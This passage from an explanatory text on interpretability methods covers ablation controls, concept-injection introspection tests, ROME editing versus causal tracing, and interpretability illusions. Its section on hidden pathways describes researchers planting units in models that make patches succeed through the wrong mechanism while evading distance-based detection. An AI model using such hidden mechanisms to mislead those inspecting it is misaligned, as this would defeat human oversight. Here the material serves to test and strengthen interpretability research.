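| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.561 | 72 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37%, so it contains less variety than a new set of equal size. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. The figure of 0.561 therefore supports the claim that circuits depend on the sample better than it supports the claim that wording matters less than sampling.

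The settings of the search can matter even more. For the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Running the search with only one of these combinations would not have shown that a very different circuit does about as well.

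Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They point out that this measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly because its minor connections vary between samples. Reporting how often each connection appears would show such a core, just as counting how often each layer is the peak shows whether the peak is stable.

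Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use these frequencies to choose the circuit. They repeat the search on many random subsets of the data, keep a component if the search selects it in nearly every subset, exclude it if the search nearly always rejects it, and otherwise leave it undecided. If the search deletes each example with probability p and a decision needs a share of subsets above τ, the decision holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for any

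r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

examples that someone adds, removes or replaces. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Protection against only five edits thus requires searches that each use about a tenth of the data, and it doesn't extend to an error that affects every example. In tests on GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

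## Is a reliable change specific to what was edited?

Suppose the researcher ablates layer 15 again on 1,000 new landmarks, and the right city's lead over the wrong one falls by 0.08 logits on average, with a standard error of 0.013. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But the ablation both removed whatever layer 15 had computed about the landmark and moved the residual stream away from its usual state. Any change of that size at that layer might shrink the lead, because disturbing a model often makes its predictions less confident.

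To measure how much of an ablation's effect depends on the layer's content, the researcher can compare it with a size-matched null, a perturbation with the same length and location but no relation to what the layer computed. Subtracting the null's effect from the ablation's effect gives the part that depends on content. If ablating layer 15 lowers the lead by 0.08 logits and the null lowers it by 0.07, only 0.01 is specific to layer 15, whereas all 0.08 would be if the null changed nothing. The researcher should test this difference itself, prompt by prompt, as when comparing two layers.

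### Controls and what they rule out

Several other controls follow the same logic, and each rules out a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Size and place | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Shuffled or sign-flipped perturbation | Size, place and the sizes of the entries | Any push made of numbers like these has the effect |
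| State from an unrelated prompt | Place, and the state is a natural one | Any other natural state has the effect |
| Random components from the same layers | Number and depth | Removing anything at this depth has the effect |
| Unrelated question | The whole intervention | The intervention favours one answer whatever the question |

A shuffle moves the entries of the perturbation to different positions in the vector. If an ablation changes four entries by (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version might be (0, 3, 2, −1). A sign flip keeps every entry in place but reverses some signs, for example (3, 1, 0, −2). All three vectors have a length of about 3.7.

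Random vectors are the usual control for steering, but they are a weak one because they barely move the state along the direction being tested. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with the direction for Paris, so a random vector of length 10 moves the state about 0.16 along it. If a Paris vector of length 10 raises the logit of "Paris" more than the random one does, the direction matters, but a Madrid vector might also have raised it by disrupting the model's recall of Rome. Comparing the Paris vector with a Madrid vector of the same length is a stricter test.

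Comparing two natural states avoids artificial vectors. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used invented drug names such as "dimicillin", where "dimi" means nothing and "-cillin" is a real ending for antibiotics. They patched states from these names into OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models read wholly invented names. States from names with a real ending strongly raised the probability of the answer that fits a real drug. States from names with a real beginning and an invented ending had a much weaker effect. Both kinds of state came from similar prompts and went into the same layers and positions, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, though, because one of the two positions with strong effects was the last token of the name, which belongs to the ending.

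### Ablations and shuffled perturbations in vision models

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applied the shuffled control to every block it ablated in five image classifiers. Because these are vision models, the results show what the test can reveal but not how language models behave. MambaVision sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its later stages combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which go through the pieces of an image in order and keep a running summary. The researchers used 50,000 photographs. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its average, then repeated the run with ten shuffled versions of the same change.

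In the smallest of three MambaVision models, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled perturbations did nearly the same damage, and the 12 blocks ranked in much the same order under both (a rank correlation of 0.83). On average, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled ones. The 90% interval for the difference in damage (real minus shuffled) ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the 0.10-point limit the researchers had set for an equivalence test.

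An ordinary sweep would have ranked one attention block as the most important because ablating it caused a drop of 1.13 points, but shuffled versions of the same perturbation caused a drop of 1.29 points. This block had received the largest perturbation relative to the stream, which partly explains its high score. Location also mattered, since perturbations of about 19% of the stream's norm caused a drop of 0.58 points at another attention block but only 0.08 at one of the Mamba blocks. A curve of single-block effects in this model therefore mostly reflects how sensitive the stream is at each block and how much each ablation perturbs it. The experiment can't show whether the sensitivity depends on block type or depth, because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage.

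The same test did find content effects in two models that use attention without Mamba. In the second layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation reduced performance by 9.7 points and the shuffled ones reduced it by 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points when calculated before rounding. In Swin-T, the real ablation reduced performance by up to 1.0 point more than the shuffled ones. Averaging over blocks can hide such effects. Eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks had a significant content effect, but some were positive and others negative, so the average was only 0.07 points.

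The near match in MambaVision partly reflects how little damage removing a block does. The average damage was 0.34 points in the smallest MambaVision model, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so MambaVision had less room for a content effect. To correct for this, the researchers divided the typical size of the content effects by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 in that MambaVision model, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content therefore mattered about as much in the MambaVision model as in Swin-T, although removing any one block did much less damage in MambaVision.

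### Small changes in log-probability without a change in rank

The result depended on the output measure. In log-probability, the effect of ablating a block differed significantly from its null for nearly every block of the smallest model, by up to about 0.1 nats. Ablating the first four Mamba blocks lowered the correct class's log-probability by 0.01 to 0.05 nats more than the nulls did. For the last two attention blocks, the nulls lowered it more than ablation did.

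The rank of the right class did not show these differences. For the attention block with the largest damage, the average of log(1 + rank) rose by 0.0238 after the real ablation, 0.0235 after the shuffled perturbations and 0.0229 after sign flips. The researchers conclude that the content of single blocks affects the model's confidence but not its ordering of the classes. Multiplying all logits by the same factor has this effect. For example, if the right class leads its only serious rival by 1 logit, it has a probability of 73%. Multiplying the logits by 1.1 raises the probability to 75%, an increase of 0.03 nats in log probability, and leaves every rank unchanged.

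Rank is a coarse measure, and the right class already ranked first in 82% of the photographs. But some of the 50,000 photographs should be close enough to a tie that a consistent shift in the evidence would change the ranking. The explanation is therefore plausible. In experiments on language models, too, a reliable difference of 0.05 nats between an ablation and its control may reflect only a sharper or flatter distribution.

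### Larger effects when whole groups are removed

Removing blocks one at a time also understated their combined effect. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest model caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Across both types of block and all three models, the joint damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum.

A null for several blocks must preserve the alignment between their perturbations. Two perturbations of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way, but only 1.4 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block separately destroys any alignment, so it makes the combined perturbation too small. The six attention blocks lost 4.2 points with separate shuffles and 7.8 points when all blocks in a stage shared one shuffle. The real ablation still lost 12.8 points more than this stricter null, which is good evidence that the blocks carry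 important content as a group. For pairs of blocks, the aligned nulls reproduced most of the extra damage. Only one of the four pairs tested this way did clearly worse under the real ablation than under the aligned null.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injection

Researchers disagree about whether language models can detect changes to their own internal states, and the main control in this dispute is asking the models unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models from the AI company Anthropic that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them. He then added a vector for a concept, such as "dust", to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an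 injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The vector might simply make the model more likely to say "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Two later experiments with openly available models used similar controls and reached different conclusions.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. Any effect must therefore have come from what the model had stored about the earlier text. They measured how much the injection changed the probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts:

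| Question | Largest change in the probability of "yes", percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clear answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater | under 0.2 |
| No right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza | 8.0 |
| Confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 |
| Whether someone had injected a concept | 39.1 |

In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, injections shifted the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about unrelated facts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the two shifts across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength. The average difference between them was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033. A general push towards or away from "yes" explains the whole effect, so the yes/no test gives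 no evidence that this model detected anything.

### Two readings of the control questions

The tiny shift on questions with clear answers is weaker evidence for detection than it looks, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured it in probabilities. With the prompt that worked best in this comparison, the injection raised "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% on the question about injection, a rise of about 4.4 in log-odds. If a factual question starts with a 0.001% probability of "yes", the same rise takes it only to 0.08%, which would count as no change in the table. The rise would also be hard to see on questions whose answer is clearly "yes", since their probability is already close to 100%. Lindsey's control has the same weakness, because when "no" is almost certain, the log-odds can shift a long way before the model's answer changes.

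The other questions are more informative. A rise of 4.4 would take a probability of 50% to about 99%, but the probabilities for questions without a right answer changed by at most 8 percentage points on average. Opposite changes on individual questions could cancel out in this average. With another prompt, however, the injection lowered the model's probability of claiming an injection from 47%, whereas a uniform push towards "yes" would have raised it.

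Answers to the confusing questions moved by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they moved more than answers to the question about injection. The injection may therefore shift answers that the model is unsure of, which may explain some of the apparent detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may interact with uncertainty. Their results are stronger evidence against a uniform bias in Qwen than against this possibility.

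Hahami and colleagues measured logits, so saturation can't have hidden a shift in their control questions. The constant offset suspected earlier doesn't affect their conclusion either, because subtracting one question's shift from the other's removes it. However, the shifts are surprisingly similar across the questions. Even a general bias would normally affect different questions by somewhat different amounts, so the experiment would be worth repeating with independent code.

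The two experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues explained the experiment to Qwen without giving it further information, the injection raised "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The large effect appeared after they added a text arguing that language models can examine their earlier internal states. The experiments also differed in model size, the number of layers injected and the wording of the prompt, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Size alone doesn't predict the outcome, since the added text raised accuracy from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 70% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama-3.3-70B.

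### Control questions closer to the real one

Injection might make a model agree to strange claims about minds and experiments, which an unrelated question about breathing underwater doesn't test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added control questions closer to this topic in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For example, they asked the models whether another model had received an injection, whether they felt as though they had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

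In many layers of Qwen3-235B, injection made the model claim that another model had received a thought as often as it claimed this about itself, so the apparent detection in those layers is probably a bias that this kind of prompt brings out. In other layers, the model made the claim about itself more often. At layer 30, with the strongest injection, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed about the cow in 16%. It reported an injection more often than either, so these controls don't account for the whole effect.

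Lederman and Mahowald's measurements also address the problem of saturation. The two researchers used the logit lens on trials in which the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. On simple questions with the answer "no", the injection lowered this ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain both results.

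Even when a model responds specifically to injection, it may not recognise the concept. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. Lindsey's results with other vectors also suggest this. At a suitable strength, a reversed concept vector worked about as well as the original, although reversed vectors have no obvious meaning.

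Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list and used the logit lens to read its preference from a late layer. With the best of 24 prompts, the readings carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, which random noise couldn't produce. The model picked "programming" almost every time that was the injected concept, but never picked "cats" or "bread". The result shows that traces of the concept remained after the researchers removed the vector but, as they acknowledge, not that the model noticed the injection. The readings carried the most information with prompts for which the model detected injections no better than chance.

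In the localisation test described earlier, Hahami and colleagues ask the model to pick the altered sentence instead of answering "yes" or "no". A bias towards "yes" therefore can't help, and neither can a preference for the first or last sentence, because they move the vector through every position in turn. With five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters reached about 65% and 88% at their best layer and strength, while the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. Accuracy was much lower at most settings. With ten sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 16.8% over the layers and strengths tested, compared with 10% by chance.

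This test still needs its own control question. The altered sentence may attract attention, which could make its number a more likely answer to almost any question about the list. For example, a researcher could inject the same vector and ask which sentence mentions an animal. If the model chose the altered sentence in answer to that question too, the localisation test would mainly measure attention.

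### Selected heads against random heads in the same layers

A control can also keep the intervention the same but apply it to different components. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, using Pythia-410M, a small older model with 384 attention heads. Their prompts contained 50 copies of the symbol B and 150 of C, or the reverse, and they measured how much swapping the counts changed the logit difference between two answer words. They then searched for a few heads whose ablation removed this change.

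For four orderings of the symbols, ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66 to 92% of the effect. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2 to 7%. In one ordering, the original effect was only 0.24 logits, but ablating a single head removed 91% of it, while ablating a random head from the same layer removed 2%. So an effect that is small in logits can still depend on a specific component.

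The search looked for heads with large effects, so the heads it found should beat random heads on the same prompts. A fairer comparison is to repeat the search on data with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues did this 99 times for the one ordering with enough distinct prompts, and the real result was significant at p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 repetitions allow.

They also tested eight heads chosen with symbols on a task not used in the search. The task was to determine whether more of 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", supported one state than the other. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from about 77%, while ablating matched random heads lowered it by 0.8 points. The heads' number and depth can't explain this difference.

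But matching the layers doesn't control for the size of the perturbation. The search began with heads whose output strongly affected the two answer words, so these heads may have larger outputs than their neighbours. Random heads with equally large outputs would be a stricter control, as would shuffled versions of the selected heads' outputs.

The result also doesn't show whether the heads weigh the evidence or only help write "yes" or "no", which both tasks required. Changing the answer words gives some evidence. Heads chosen using "various" and "successful" as the answers removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen separately for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. The heads' effect is therefore not limited to one pair of words, but at least part of it depends on the answer words.

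### Controls that are too harsh or too weak

A null can do more damage than the real ablation for reasons unrelated to content. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 percentage points, and the shuffled versions caused a drop of 10.1. A shuffle can move a large number into an entry that is normally small, creating a state that the model never reaches on its own, so the larger drop doesn't show that the layer's content protects the model. A change of 50 is ordinary in an entry that usually varies by 50 but extreme in one that usually varies by 1. Many transformers have a few entries that are much larger than the rest, so this is a risk in language models too.

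Sign flips are a useful second control because they avoid that problem by keeping the size of every entry. In MambaVision they gave almost the same results as shuffles, so unusual entries probably don't explain the near match there. But a sign flip leaves about half of the entries unchanged, so it may remove little of the content if a few large entries carry most of it. Outputs from other images are natural states, but substituting them, like any resample ablation, disturbs the stream more than substituting the average does. It did more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks.

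Random vectors often have the opposite problem and affect the model too little. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of the same length as their concept vectors hardly changed the probability of "yes". This rules out length as the explanation, but random directions are more likely than meaningful ones to stay within an activation plateau, where a perturbation has almost no effect. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 was less sensitive to random vectors than to concept vectors, but random vectors did sometimes trigger reports of an injection. They began to do so only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he mostly used, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

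A researcher can deal with this by testing the null at several strengths, including the one where it changes the model's output distribution as much as the real vector does. If the real vector still has a larger effect on the answer of interest at that strength, a larger overall change in the output can't be the reason.

One random draw isn't enough either. In the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten. The replacement value in the real ablation also matters, because it determines the size of the null. In the MambaVision experiments with enlarged images, ablations did 0.23 points more damage than their nulls when the replacement averages came from images of the new size. With averages from the old size, the difference disappeared, because the poor replacement added the same kind of damage to both the ablations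 and the nulls.

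## What does a single-layer effect show about mechanism?

Suppose a patch has passed every check so far. The researcher copies the layer-15 state at the landmark's last token from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, and the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" falls by 2 logits. The drop recurs with new landmarks, and equally large changes with other content don't produce it. Researchers draw conclusions of very different strength from results like this. In the table, each claim needs a premise that the claims above it don't:

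| Claim | Added premise | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this state changes the output | The effect is larger than noise | The largest of 32 effects when no layer has a real one |
| The state carries the relevant information | The effect depends on the content of the change | Single-block ablations in the smallest MambaVision model, which did no more damage on average than shuffled versions |
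| The model uses this information on natural inputs | Later layers process the patched state as they process natural ones | A patch that works through a normally silent pathway |
| The computation happens here | No earlier layer did the work, and no other layer also does it | Copying the landmark's embeddings, which changes the answer before any layer has computed anything |
| This is the best place to edit | A change works best where the model does the work | Facts in GPT-J |

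The patch in the example supports the claim that the state carries information about the landmark, especially if a state from a prompt about the Prado raises "Madrid" in the same way. Like any patch of the whole stream, it gives little evidence of where the computation happens. Patching only layer 15's own output tests that better, though another layer may perform the same computation. The claims are ordered by how much they assume, but one doesn't necessarily imply another, since an edit can succeed at a layer that never stored the fact.

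### Storing a fact and overriding it

Meng and colleagues used tracing, their method of restoring states on a noised prompt, to decide which layers ROME should edit. The assumption was that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and scored the edit as

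rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If the edit raises this probability from 1% to 99%, for example, the score is 0.98/0.99, or 99%.

At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where tracing located the fact, the correlation would be positive. When Hase and colleagues pooled nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

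The contrast between these percentages exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. Scores so close to 100% also leave little variation for tracing to predict.

But this ceiling can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also found no relationship when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts and on similar subjects that the edit should not have changed. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

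Some relation between tracing results and editing success returned in a variant called fact forcing, which imitates tracing. The researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and edit the model until it answers "Spain" anyway. When they made these edits by fine-tuning, tracing results explained about 3 more points of the variance in editing success, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. The noise seems to explain the increase, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit had little effect. Even in this variant, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing results to choose the layer.

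Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a state carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing requires a place where a change can override that information. Many layers may be able to do this, whether or not they ordinarily supply the fact. Hase and colleagues found this possibility surprising because transformers don't tolerate arbitrary reordering of their layers, but it is less surprising given Lad and colleagues' later finding that swapping neighbouring middle layers does little harm.

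A successful edit doesn't confirm a localisation claim, and causal tracing can correctly show where information is without helping to choose a layer to edit. Tracing may still help with other choices, such as which token to edit. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, where tracing had found large effects, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short English prompts, and caution that larger models may behave differently.

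### A direction that combines an unused signal with a silent one

An edit or patch can also succeed by creating a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a very small network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

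The first value, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always zero, so only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output.

A researcher can now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies along it.

| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
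|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction changes the output as much as patching h₃, although patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁. Because the patch can only move the state along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, it adds 2 to each. The output gives h₂ a weight of 2, so it rises by 4.

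For any direction v of length 1, the change in output is

Δoutput = (x′ − x) · (v · a) · (v · b)

where a = (1, 0, 1) holds the weights from the input and b = (0, 2, 1) the weights to the output. The first product measures how strongly the direction varies with the input, and the second how strongly it affects the output. A patch needs both, but nothing requires them to come from the same part of the direction.

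MLP blocks allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the vector inside an MLP block has 3,072 entries, but the block writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the block therefore have no effect on its output, though they may still vary with the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if it had been given the source prompt. The feature was which of the two names came first. They searched for one direction inside the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute very little to this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much the right name's lead fell, as a percentage of the original lead, which averaged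 about 3.5 logits. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where the "unused part" is the part that the name movers can't read, all three patches have similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carries the feature. Inside the MLP block, the effect mostly disappears without the unused part, and patching the whole state slightly favors the right name. A much larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole state is a warning sign. The whole state could contain two signals that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in block after block. They also found a direction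 with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the block could not have learned anything about names.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along an optimised direction changed the answer about a landmark, while patching the entire MLP state had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues then showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along a single such direction. That would explain why ROME works at layers where tracing doesn't detect the fact. The result shows that ROME edits can work through a normally inactive pathway, but not that all of them do.

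### The dispute about what counts as an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations its proponents would accept. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

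The small network illustrates the first objection. If a researcher describes its hidden state with rotated axes, the mixed direction takes the place of h₃ and the network computes the same outputs. Its behaviour therefore gives no reason to call h₃, rather than the mixed direction, the real carrier of the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede this in a footnote but argue that real transformers are different, because a rotation there would have to mix activations inside an MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture.

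That answer is convincing for the layer-8 block, where removing the unused part and patching the whole block support the same conclusion. It helps less in judging how often the problem arises. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP block that lies between two components exchanging a feature, but the existence of these directions doesn't establish how often an ordinary search will pick one. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

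### States that the model never reaches on natural inputs

A normally silent pathway can become active only if the patch produces an off-distribution state, one that natural inputs don't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching can easily do this by accident. Suppose that natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also found that three common methods, including DAS and adding an average difference between two classes, produced states in language models that differed from natural ones.

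Such a departure can be harmless, because a later layer's computation may not depend on the direction in which the state has moved. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the intervention.

They give an example with three units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. For a state (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), the units compute

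- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network answers "A", and otherwise "B". There are two natural states of each class. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), turns both B states into "A":

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
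| A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first patched state gets the right answer only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count this as evidence about how the network recognises class A. The second success uses unit 1, which also responds to one of the natural A states. The same vector can therefore work through an ordinary pathway on one prompt and through one that is inactive on the natural states on another.

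Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state back to the nearest point between natural states of the intended class. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patched states, and the network then outputs "B" for both. They take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the projection also removes the success that used unit 1. The point is the average of the two natural A states, and this network doesn't classify that average as A. An average of natural states can therefore be unnatural itself, which is also a risk with mean ablation.

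Grant and colleagues' main remedy is to add a penalty during the search for a direction, which pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended features. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In a small synthetic network, the penalty also helped the directions work on classes outside the training set. They caution that a smaller departure from natural states makes a hidden pathway less likely but can't rule one out.

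### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four models (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B). Each added unit becomes active only when a later state goes beyond the most extreme value it reaches on the test prompts. The models therefore answer those prompts as before, and switching the added units off after a patch shows how much the patch's effect depended on them.

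In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran DAS on the altered models and counted a success as dominated by the planted pathways when those pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead. For three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted pathways dominated 81 to 100% of the successes. For the fourth kind, in which every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual, they dominated 6 to 25%.

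The second task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". With the same three kinds of pathway, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to its strong natural signal for this task. An optimiser seems to take whichever route is easier, and its objective rewards the right answer by any route. But the planted pathways were designed to be powerful, so these percentages don't show how often natural pathways mislead researchers.

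They also barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unaltered model and the 32 directions along which the states varied most. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, DAS still succeeded in 12 to 26% of cases, and the planted pathways dominated in all of them. A researcher who knew only the success rate might have concluded that the remaining directions also encode gender.

The distance between a patched state and natural ones did not reveal these false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes through the wrong mechanism were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine successes were. A plausible reason is that changing the answer through a planted pathway takes only a small shift in the state, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes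 a larger one.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They reran the patched model, held every later neuron within the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for the three kinds of pathway that push single neurons out of range, but it was designed to detect those pathways, so the high scores are a check that it works as intended. For pathways that kept every neuron in range, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some models, but no version of the test was reliable everywhere.

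They also tried to prevent the problem by penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers, but tested this only in GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the genuine directions, since at least 92% of the remaining successes on this task still depended on the planted pathways.

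### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Makelov and colleagues' result with random weights is an example of a wider problem. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar failures, in which a complete analysis produces an explanation for a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

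Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights and 300 film reviews. Many correlations between the model's internal states and the reviews' sentiment were significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the spurious correlations. The probe's success is less likely to be noise, because even random layers pass on information about which words a review contains. The probe shows that the internal states carry information about sentiment, but an untrained model can't be using that information to judge reviews.

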